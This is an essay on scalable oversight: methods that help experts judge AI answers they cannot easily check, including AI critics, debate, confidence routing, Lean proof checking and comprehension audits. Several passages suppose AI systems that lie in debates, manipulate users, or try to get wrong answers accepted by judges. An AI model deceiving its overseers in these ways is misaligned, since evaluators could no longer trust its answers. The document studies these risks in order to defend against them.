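A wrong legal answer may cite real rules but misapply one, so looking up the rules seems to support it. Suppose the facts in an answer check out 95% of the time when the answer is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. A reader who was 75% confident in the answer should be only 76% confident after confirming the facts. To learn more, the reader has to check something that would probably fail if the answer were wrong, such as whether the rule applies to this case.

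Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that the AI's answers held anyone back, but its scores are a good reason to include people without AI help in every such study.

### Criticisms written by an AI

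An AI critic reads the system's answer and lists possible flaws, ideally with the exact location of each. The judge checks each criticism and then accepts or rejects the answer. This works only if the judge can tell the real flaws on the list from the invented ones.

Invented flaws are a serious problem when the system being judged is strong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the critic objects to 8 of the wrong answers and a fifth of the correct ones. The judge then has 206 objections to check, of which 198 are unfounded. A judge who upholds 6 of the 8 sound objections and 5% of the unfounded ones will catch 6 errors and reject about 10 correct answers. A more cautious critic would invent fewer flaws but probably also miss more real ones.

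The best-known AI critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2024 to find bugs in code. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call the result mixed, because CriticGPT did better than individual people but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A model that can solve a problem isn't necessarily a good critic of other solutions. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one.

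*LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes an AI critic that watches a conversation between a person and a possibly manipulative AI. After each turn, the critic either sends the person private advice or stays silent. This could help when the person doesn't know that anything needs checking. But the person has to decide which of the two AI systems to believe, and may have no more reason to trust the critic than the other AI.

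### Debate

If a judge can't tell whether a criticism is sound, another AI could criticise the criticism. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems reply to each other over several rounds before the judge picks a winner. If developers train the systems to win, a debater that lies risks letting its opponent win by exposing the lie. The method works only if the judge can follow a refutation and lying about the subject is harder than exposing a lie.

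*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people in place of AI systems, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for the right or wrong answer to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge talked to only one person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

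Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with AI debaters. The judges in this table were all human:

| Who argued | Accuracy with one consultant | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

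Debate with GPT-4 brought no gain in the earlier experiment, probably because GPT-4 argued badly. It often repeated quotations, and it lied so poorly that judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues had their model write 16 versions of each argument and use the most persuasive one. In their experiment, judges who saw no arguments scored 60%.

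Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is the most encouraging result for debate, because selecting for persuasive answers usually favours well-presented answers over true ones. Having an opponent seems to have changed that, at least where the judge could trust the quotations.

In both experiments, the debaters' only advantage was that they had read the story. An expert judging a superhuman system may have all the evidence and still not understand it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. The judges also made avoidable mistakes. In a quarter of the human debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

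People judging debates answered 88% of such questions correctly, while a language model that could read the stories answered 92.5% correctly on its own. Khan and colleagues treat the 92.5% as a ceiling, because debate is meant for models that might not answer honestly when asked directly. That is a fair reason to study debate, but an evaluator whose model does answer honestly would get more accurate answers by asking it directly.

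Critics object that consultancy is too easy to beat, because no useful system argues for the wrong answer half the time. A harder comparison is *open consultancy*, in which the model argues for the answer it rates most likely to be correct. Recchia and colleagues report that when Kenton and colleagues tried this in 2024 with weak AI judges, debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy in overall accuracy, though it helped when the model was wrong. In the conference version of their study, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), they say they know of no published test in which any oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

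When the judge of a debate rules against a system that is usually right, the system's answer may still be more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose the system is right nine times in ten and the judge is right 84% of the time, whichever side is true. The odds are 9 to 1 in the system's favour before the debate, and the verdict counts against it by 84 to 16. That leaves a 63% chance that the system was right, so overturning its answer would usually be a mistake. A confident verdict is stronger evidence. When Khan's judges were at least 75% sure, they were right 94% of the time, which is just enough to overturn such a system's answer, but not enough to overturn one from a system that is right 99 times in 100.

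*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for mistakes by the human judge, whereas earlier proofs that debate can work treated the judge's decisions as correct by definition. The paper's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the judge carries out the check wrongly. If those rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time, and five independent rounds at most about 0.2% of the time. But a judge who misunderstands a concept will probably misapply it in every round, so the later rounds may add little protection.

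### Sending the judge only the uncertain cases

With *confidence routing*, the AI judges every item and gives its confidence in each verdict. The evaluator keeps the high-confidence verdicts and sends the other items to people. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people judge the low-confidence items better than the AI does.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and decided whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with the majority verdict as its confidence. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of online workers.

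On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. These were 14.6% of all the sentences, so giving them to people raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605), or 1.6 percentage points, to 89.3%. People therefore improved on an AI that was more accurate than they were overall, which teams in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone usually failed to do.

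The researchers also tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Only one improved their accuracy overall, showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. With this evidence, people did better when the AI was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided) and no worse when it was wrong. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did even better if the AI was right, but worse than unaided if it was wrong. A one-round debate made no difference, perhaps because people had twice as much to read.

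Routing combined with the evidence reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the final trial was open to people who had done the task before. In a later round, workers' individual unaided scores had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse. So help that works for novices could be useless or harmful for experts. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which makes routing look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

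Routing can't catch the AI's confident mistakes. Based on the published accuracies, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences that no person saw, so even perfect human judges could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. An evaluator should therefore also send people a random sample of the confident verdicts. The evaluator should also report the score beside that of the second baseline, which here would be to mark every sentence as accurate.

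### As the gap widens

All this help has to keep working as systems improve and the experts stay much the same. Engels and colleagues measured how often oversight succeeded in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding backdoors in code, and wargames. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the results, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success in every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

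The researchers measured the gap in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. In an evenly balanced game, the weaker side's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

which is 50% for equals, 24% at a gap of 200 points and 9% at 400. Oversight games needn't be balanced, so the real figures depend on the rules and on how much they favour the overseer. The chain of overseers that Engels and colleagues studied keeps each gap small, but every link can fail. If each of five links works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 59% of the time.

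Recchia and colleagues describe the debate results somewhat differently, saying that stronger judges did better but stronger debaters made no difference. They point out that the questions never got harder, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers. A human expert doesn't become more knowledgeable when a new version of a system arrives, and people will probably use the new version for harder questions. An evaluator should therefore test again, for each major version, how well any kind of help works.

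### Experts facing a system that beats them

Nearly all the judges in these experiments were students, online workers or freelancers, and most of the models were worse than specialists at the task. The trial in which GPT-4 outscored physicians is an exception, but it tested ordinary chat rather than critiques, debate or routing. Recchia and colleagues note that confirmation bias may be weaker in experts, who find checking easier. But experts could also do worse than lay people, for example by rejecting unfamiliar answers that lay people would accept. We can't tell from the existing experiments which effect is larger.

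An experiment on giving experts AI help would need an answer key that doesn't rely on the experts' opinions. Chess endings are probably the easiest place to start. Grandmasters could judge the moves of a program that is stronger than they are but still makes mistakes, and a tablebase would supply the key. A second experiment could use written mathematical proofs that someone has separately translated into Lean. The organisers would first have to show that the system beats the experts in the experiment on the problems being used. They should use the system's own errors rather than planted ones.

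The organisers would then randomly assign answers to experts with each of the four kinds of help and to experts with none. The experts should know which answer the system prefers, because they would know in practice. An AI judge would check the same answers alone, using as much computing as the help used. The organisers would also calculate the score for accepting every answer.

Each of the five groups of experts would need to judge about 150 wrong answers for the organisers to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 75% from one of 60%. A system that errs once in a hundred answers would have to produce about 15,000 answers to yield that many errors, so the organisers would need to collect them in advance. Each group would also judge as many correct answers, so at an hour per answer the five groups would spend about 1,500 hours in total. Accepting every answer looks far worse when half the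 answers are wrong, so the organisers would have to adjust the results to the system's real error rate before comparing them with the two baselines.

In the first run, the system and the helpers would try to be accurate. In the second, the system should try to get its wrong answers accepted, since a deliberate lie may not contain the contradictions that expose an honest mistake. The organisers should also repeat the experiment with a stronger version of the system and harder problems. If an expert with help beats both baselines by three points on the first version but by only one on the next, the evaluator has some warning that the method may soon stop working.

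## Replacing or narrowing expert judgement where it fails

When experts can't judge an answer reliably even with AI help, an evaluator can use another method, such as a proof checker or a clinical trial, for part of the decision. The evaluator can also keep the experts but ask them an easier question. Both approaches still depend on human judgement in some places, and the evaluator needs to know exactly where.

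### What a proof checker settles

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its model Astra found the arguments using about $2,000 of computing. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

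The manuscripts run to 249 pages, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a reader needs to read only 12 formal statements to know what Lean has proved. The reader should also check whether the Lean files add their own axioms, which are assumed without proof, or contain the word "sorry", which marks a step as unproved but lets later steps use it. The main files for the ten results do neither.

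The reader can therefore trust that the formal statements follow from Lean's standard axioms, but still has to judge whether they match the paper's claims. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* discusses how a formal statement can fail to match the original, using the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. If someone translates this as "every prime greater than 2 and less than 3 is odd", Lean will accept a proof because there are no such primes to check. "Every prime between 2 and 100 is odd" does apply to some primes, but it covers only a tiny part of the original claim.

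In real projects, such mistakes can go unnoticed in the definitions. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about a series of random steps. In the intended version, step k becomes known only at time k + 1, and its expected value, given everything known at time k, is zero. An earlier Lean version treated the step as already known at time k. A known number equals its expected value, so every step had to be zero, and the theorem covered only a process that never moves. The developers later corrected this in a change titled "Fix vacuity".

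Qiu and colleagues also tested whether AI models can do this part of the work. They collected 197 cases from 18 Lean projects, and in 110 of them the formal statement didn't match its source. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right in 82.7% of cases, compared with 55.8% for answering "no match" every time. GPT-6 Astra supplied the labels, and a person judged only the cases it was unsure about. Sol and Astra both come from OpenAI, so they may make the same mistakes, which would make Sol's score too high.

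Experts can do this reading much faster than they can check a proof. The formal statement and proof of one theorem about Brownian motion (a kind of random movement) depend on 227 items in the project, but a tool picked out only 14 that a person needs to read to check what the statement means.

Much of this reading can remain undone even after a large release. When OpenAI published its much bigger batch of results that October, it had formalised 300 main results from 719 manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Qiu and colleagues cite one case where the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits that requirement, and OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes. The number of Lean files also doesn't show whether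 the main result has been formalised. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists one group of papers that initially had about a thousand files for companion results and none for the headline result.

### What human reviewers found in the ten results

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 expert assessments of the ten August results. No confirmed error in a main result survives in those assessments. This is encouraging, but the 18 documents don't represent 18 independent reviewers, and three of the results had only one assessment each. Sienicki and Sienicki also organised the reviews and contributed to them, so they were partly assessing their own project.

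One assessment did seem to find an error, in chapter 6, on players trying to win many copies of a quantum game at once. One assumption in the proof is that players who have won certain games still have a substantial chance of losing a typical remaining one. In the manuscript, a bar over the symbol for winning means losing. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewers read a condition about winning. Their objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and they withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

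This was a false rejection, and the reviewers could correct it because they had objected to a specific line. If they had only called the argument unconvincing, nobody could have traced the problem to a missing bar. An evaluator should have someone check every serious objection against the original document, especially if it depends on a sign, an index or a small mark.

The reviewers have not fully checked chapter 8, which gives the largest possible volume of a certain type of convex shape. One assessment recommended minor revisions, and the other recommended major ones because several steps were too compressed to verify. The reviewers found no errors, and Lean has accepted a proof of the main result. The remaining doubt is therefore about the written argument, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from it or reuse its method.

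The same gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding its proof appeared later in August, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a consistent way to describe its points with complex numbers. An influential 1996 paper had claimed this was impossible. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that Alpöge wrote his paper with Claude, and that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid found it too badly written to check quickly. An OpenAI researcher then formalised a version of the statement. Abouzaid said this was making mathematicians confident that the statement is correct, but that they had only just begun working to understand the proof and connect it to the formal one.

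A proof checker also can't establish whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, specialists complained that two of the ten results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. One of the specialists, Stephen Miller, said a key argument about sphere packing first appeared in a 2016 paper he co-wrote. OpenAI said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. The specialists recognised the ideas because they knew the literature, so experts should keep judging novelty and credit.

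### Replication

Sienicki and Sienicki describe several papers by specialists who extended the ten results. Such extensions can be better evidence than a favourable review. The strongest support comes from Song's paper on the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. OpenAI had shown that in n dimensions it is hard even to find a grid point within n^(1/400) times the shortest distance. Song raised that factor to almost n^(1/8), which in a million dimensions is a change from about 1.04 to about 5.6. If both papers define the problem in the same way, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, so OpenAI's conclusion would hold even if its own proof contained a mistake.

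Other follow-up papers confirm less of OpenAI's work than they might seem to. OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Alain Connes by constructing infinitely many different groups that all give rise to the same algebraic object. Zhou separately found a pair of such groups, which is enough to disprove the conjecture but doesn't confirm the infinite family. Zhou also had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, so the two proofs aren't fully independent. Liu's paper on chapter 8 works out which shapes reach the maximum volume, but it doesn't test OpenAI's proof that no shape can exceed that maximum.

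In experimental fields, replication means that another team repeats the study with new data. This guards against luck and one laboratory's mistakes, but two teams that use the same faulty instrument can get the same wrong result. An evaluator should ask what the second team did differently and whether that difference could have exposed an error in the first study.

### Experiments and recorded outcomes

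An experiment can test an answer that no expert understands. A chemist can measure whether a molecule binds to its target without knowing why an AI system chose it. A randomised trial can show whether patients recover better with a system's advice, even if no physician can follow the reasoning behind it. Experts still have to choose the outcome to measure and watch for harms that nobody planned to record. If they measure only how soon patients go home, advice to discharge them too early will look good.

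Outcome tests are poor at ruling out rare but serious harms. If a trial of 300 patients finds no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 patients with no serious harm. Outcomes also take time to observe. A trial that measures five-year survival evaluates a version of the system that is more than five years old, which the developer has probably replaced several times since.

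Existing records are faster to use, but they provide little evidence of whether rejected advice would have worked. A randomised trial can test this when the advice is safe enough to try.

Strategies are the hardest case, because an organisation usually carries out a strategy only once. Suppose a plan has a one-in-ten chance of causing an irreversible disaster and otherwise appears to succeed. Someone who initially thought the plan was equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry this risk should be only 53% confident that it is safe after seeing it succeed once. A failure would be much more informative, but it would come too late to prevent the disaster.

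People can sometimes divide a strategy into reversible steps and decide in advance which results would make them stop. They can then learn from the results before they commit fully. But a small trial may not reveal a failure that occurs only at full scale, such as a shortage that begins once everyone follows the same plan. If no safe test could reveal the dangerous failure, the evaluator should say so and not treat a panel's favourable vote as a substitute for a test. Decision-makers may then reasonably prefer a reversible plan, even if experts rate it somewhat lower.

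### Asking about one error at a time

Checking one suspected error is often easier than judging a whole solution. Nie, Ye and colleagues built a system around this idea in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). One AI component breaks a solution into pieces and looks for possible errors, and another decides whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. On research-level problems, a small model could tell a right solution from a wrong one 68% of the time when given one of each, while the same model could tell a serious error from a spurious or minor one 90% of the time. Human experts probably show a similar difference, but the researchers didn't measure it.

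The system also found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after the revisions. In another paper, the system caught a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

Nie and colleagues mainly want to save experts from reading bad solutions. If only 5% of a system's proofs are right, an expert has to read 20 on average to find a correct one. On the research-level problems, the filter rejected 58% of the wrong proofs and about 5% of the correct ones, which would reduce the reading to 9.4 proofs. A filter that took repeated votes on each whole solution would reduce it to 13.8. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers set the filters' thresholds on the same problems they used for the test.

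For a system that is right 98% of the time, the same filter would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one, so it would be a bad way to reject answers automatically. The evaluator could still use it to flag possible errors for experts to check.

### Asking specialists only what they can rule out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* describes a method for multiple-choice questions, *partitioned supervision*, in which each specialist only has to say whether the answer lies in their own field. Suppose a question asks which of four types of disease a patient has, and there is one specialist for each type. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the patient's disease is in their field. A yes gives the evaluator the correct answer, while a no rules out one wrong answer, and the evaluator can then check whether the AI system chose that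 wrong answer.

The evaluator can estimate the system's accuracy from the ruled-out answers alone. Call the number of options K, the accuracy A, and the *conflict rate* c, which is how often the system chose the option that the specialist ruled out. The system is wrong with probability 1 − A. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist had a 1 in K − 1 chance of ruling out that one. So

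c = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1) × c.

With four options and a conflict rate of 5%, the accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%.

The easier question requires more answers. Matching the precision of n correct answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out options, where K is the number of options per question and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.4 times as many with four options and 85% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

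The method depends on choosing the ruled-out option from the wrong ones with equal probability. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 85% of patients who don't have heart disease and diagnoses the rest with heart disease. Always asking the cardiologist about these patients would give a conflict rate of 15% and an estimated accuracy of 55%, while never asking the cardiologist would give no conflicts and an estimate of 100%. The evaluator therefore can't choose specialists by who is free.

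Specialists' mistakes also distort the result. Suppose each specialist misses 4% of the cases in their own field and makes no other mistakes. A system that chooses among four options and has a true accuracy of 95% would appear about 91% accurate. This is especially a risk with a superhuman system, which may recognise an unusual heart disease that the cardiologist has wrongly ruled out. An evaluator who knows how often specialists miss cases can correct for it, as with the accuracy formula for ordinary verdicts, but the correction is again sensitive to small errors in that rate.

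Other tasks don't fit the method at all, because the specialists' fields overlap, the right answer is missing from the list, or, as with a request for a ten-year strategy, there is no fixed set of options. The method has also been tested only with specialists' replies generated from existing answer keys, which confirmed that the formula works but not that real specialists would answer reliably.

### Auditing whether people still understand the work

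In AI research, people may approve work that none of them understands. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to detect this. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it, as in an oral exam for a doctorate. The meeting might last 90 minutes, and the researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

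For every important part of the work, at least one person must be able to explain the design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its choices. The team needs a good working knowledge of the results, but doesn't have to explain the internal causes of a model's behaviour, since nobody in the field fully can. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the company may also withdraw earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues want this check early because flaws that reach a trained model are hard to remove, and people may never detect them.

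A company wouldn't need to audit everything. If a share q of its projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These numbers hold only if auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60% of failures, the first case would require 29 audits instead of 17.

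The audits are still a proposal, so nobody knows how often auditors would agree with each other or how often a well-rehearsed team would fool them. Passing an audit would be only indirect evidence that the work is right, because a team can understand an experiment thoroughly and still share its mistaken assumption. But an evaluator who relies on a team's own review of AI-written work would at least learn whether the team was able to review it.

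### What to report

Readers need to know which parts of an evaluation rest on expert judgement and which rest on something else. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) is a good example. AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean version. The paper lists what Lean has checked, notes the exception (some comparisons that rest on other people's results), and points to the differences between the formal and written statements. It also states that its author read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendix, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

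Anyone who publishes an expert evaluation of an AI system should report at least the following:

1. Who judged the work, how the evaluator chose them, and what experience they had with this exact task. If they used AI help, name the system.
2. What the evaluator asked them, including the possible verdicts, the time allowed, and whether they could see the system's name or a reference answer. Give the exact version of every document, so that others can trace a mistake like the missing bar.
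3. The estimated detection rate and false rejection rate, with their uncertainty and the kind of test answers used to measure them. If nobody measured these rates, say so beside the headline score.
4. How often the experts agreed before they discussed the work. Give the counts for each combination of verdicts, because a single figure can hide disagreement about the rare bad answers.
5. What could have made the judges err together, such as the same training, the same AI assistant, or a discussion before they voted. Report any payment from the developer, and whether the developer had already used these judges' ratings to improve the system.
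6. What nobody checked. For example: "Lean accepted the main theorem, and two number theorists confirmed that the formal statement matches the paper. Nobody has checked the written proof of Lemma 4 or searched for earlier work."
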